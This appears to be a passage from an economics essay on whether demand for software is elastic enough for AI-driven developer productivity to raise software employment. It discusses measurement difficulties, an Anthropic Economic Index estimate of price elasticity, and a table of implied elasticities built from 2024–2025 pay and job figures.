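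Firms that build their own software instead of buying it can create work even as they hurt the companies that sell it. Suppose five developers maintain a product that 100 firms subscribe to. If 30 firms cancel and build their own versions, and each version takes a tenth of one person's time to maintain, those firms need the equivalent of three full-time workers. The seller loses 30% of its income but has nearly the same product to maintain. The new work may not go to software workers, since an accountant could look after a small tool. If it does, this would help explain why developer jobs are moving out of the technology sector.

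### Why nobody has measured the elasticity well

The optimists are right only if demand for software is elastic, meaning that purchases grow by a larger percentage than the price falls. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies Jevons' paradox to software but leaves open whether demand will grow faster than costs fall. To find out, a researcher would need data on software prices and purchases, including how purchases changed when prices moved for reasons unrelated to demand.

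Even the price of software is hard to observe. Much software is made to order or for a firm's own use, so there are no repeat sales of the same item to compare. Official statisticians estimate the price of such software partly from what programmers earn. If an agent lets a developer finish twice as much for the same salary, the true price has fallen by half, but a measure based on salaries may barely move. Quantity is also hard to measure, because counting apps gives a tip calculator the same weight as a banking system.

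Measuring spending avoids some of these problems, because spending rises after a price cut only if demand is elastic. Malo and colleagues found that purchased software's share of US investment has grown. Elastic demand could explain this, but so could companies rushing to buy products with AI in them, even if prices had not fallen.

Researchers have better price data for AI itself. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compared tasks that businesses gave to Claude. After allowing for differences between tasks, it found that businesses used Claude 0.29% less for tasks that cost 1% more. Without that adjustment, they used it 3% more, probably because the costlier tasks were worth more to them.

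The elasticity of 0.29 measures how firms' use of AI responds to its price, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that demand for software projects responds weakly to their price. Suppose AI makes up a tenth of the cost of a project. A 10% cut in the price of AI then makes the project 1% cheaper. If firms use 2.9% more AI because they start 2.9% more projects, the elasticity of demand for projects is 2.9, which would be very good for software jobs. If AI is half the cost, the same 0.29 implies an elasticity of demand for projects of about 0.6.

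*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) had a similar difficulty estimating how the amount of text a model processes per request responds to the model's price. The estimate ranged from −0.12 to +0.19 depending on the statistical method, so even the direction of the effect was uncertain. People give harder work to better models, and better models cost more, which hides the effect of price.

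Another approach is to infer demand from jobs and pay, using the earlier supply and demand model. Between 2024 and 2025, developer jobs grew by 1.4%. Median pay for developers and testers together rose by 2.0%, from $131,450 to $134,040, while the median for all workers rose by 3.0%, so software pay fell by about 1% relative to the median for all workers. In Indeed's data, advertised software pay rose by a similar 2.1% in the year to December 2025.

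Suppose AI made developers 10% more productive that year, which is only a guess. The table shows the elasticity that would fit those figures, depending on how much demand for software changed for reasons other than price.

| Change in demand from other causes | Implied elasticity of demand |
|---|---|
| −5%, for example from high interest rates | 1.5 |
| None | 1.0 |
| +5%, for example from the AI boom | 0.6 |

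Further productivity gains would add jobs at a given level of pay if the elasticity is 1.5, and remove them if it is 0.6. Nobody knows which row is right, and 5% is a small change in a market where job postings fell by 39% in nine months of 2022. The figures also come from a year when few companies had coding agents. Agents should change productivity more, which would make the elasticity easier to estimate once employment and pay data for 2026 and 2027 are available.
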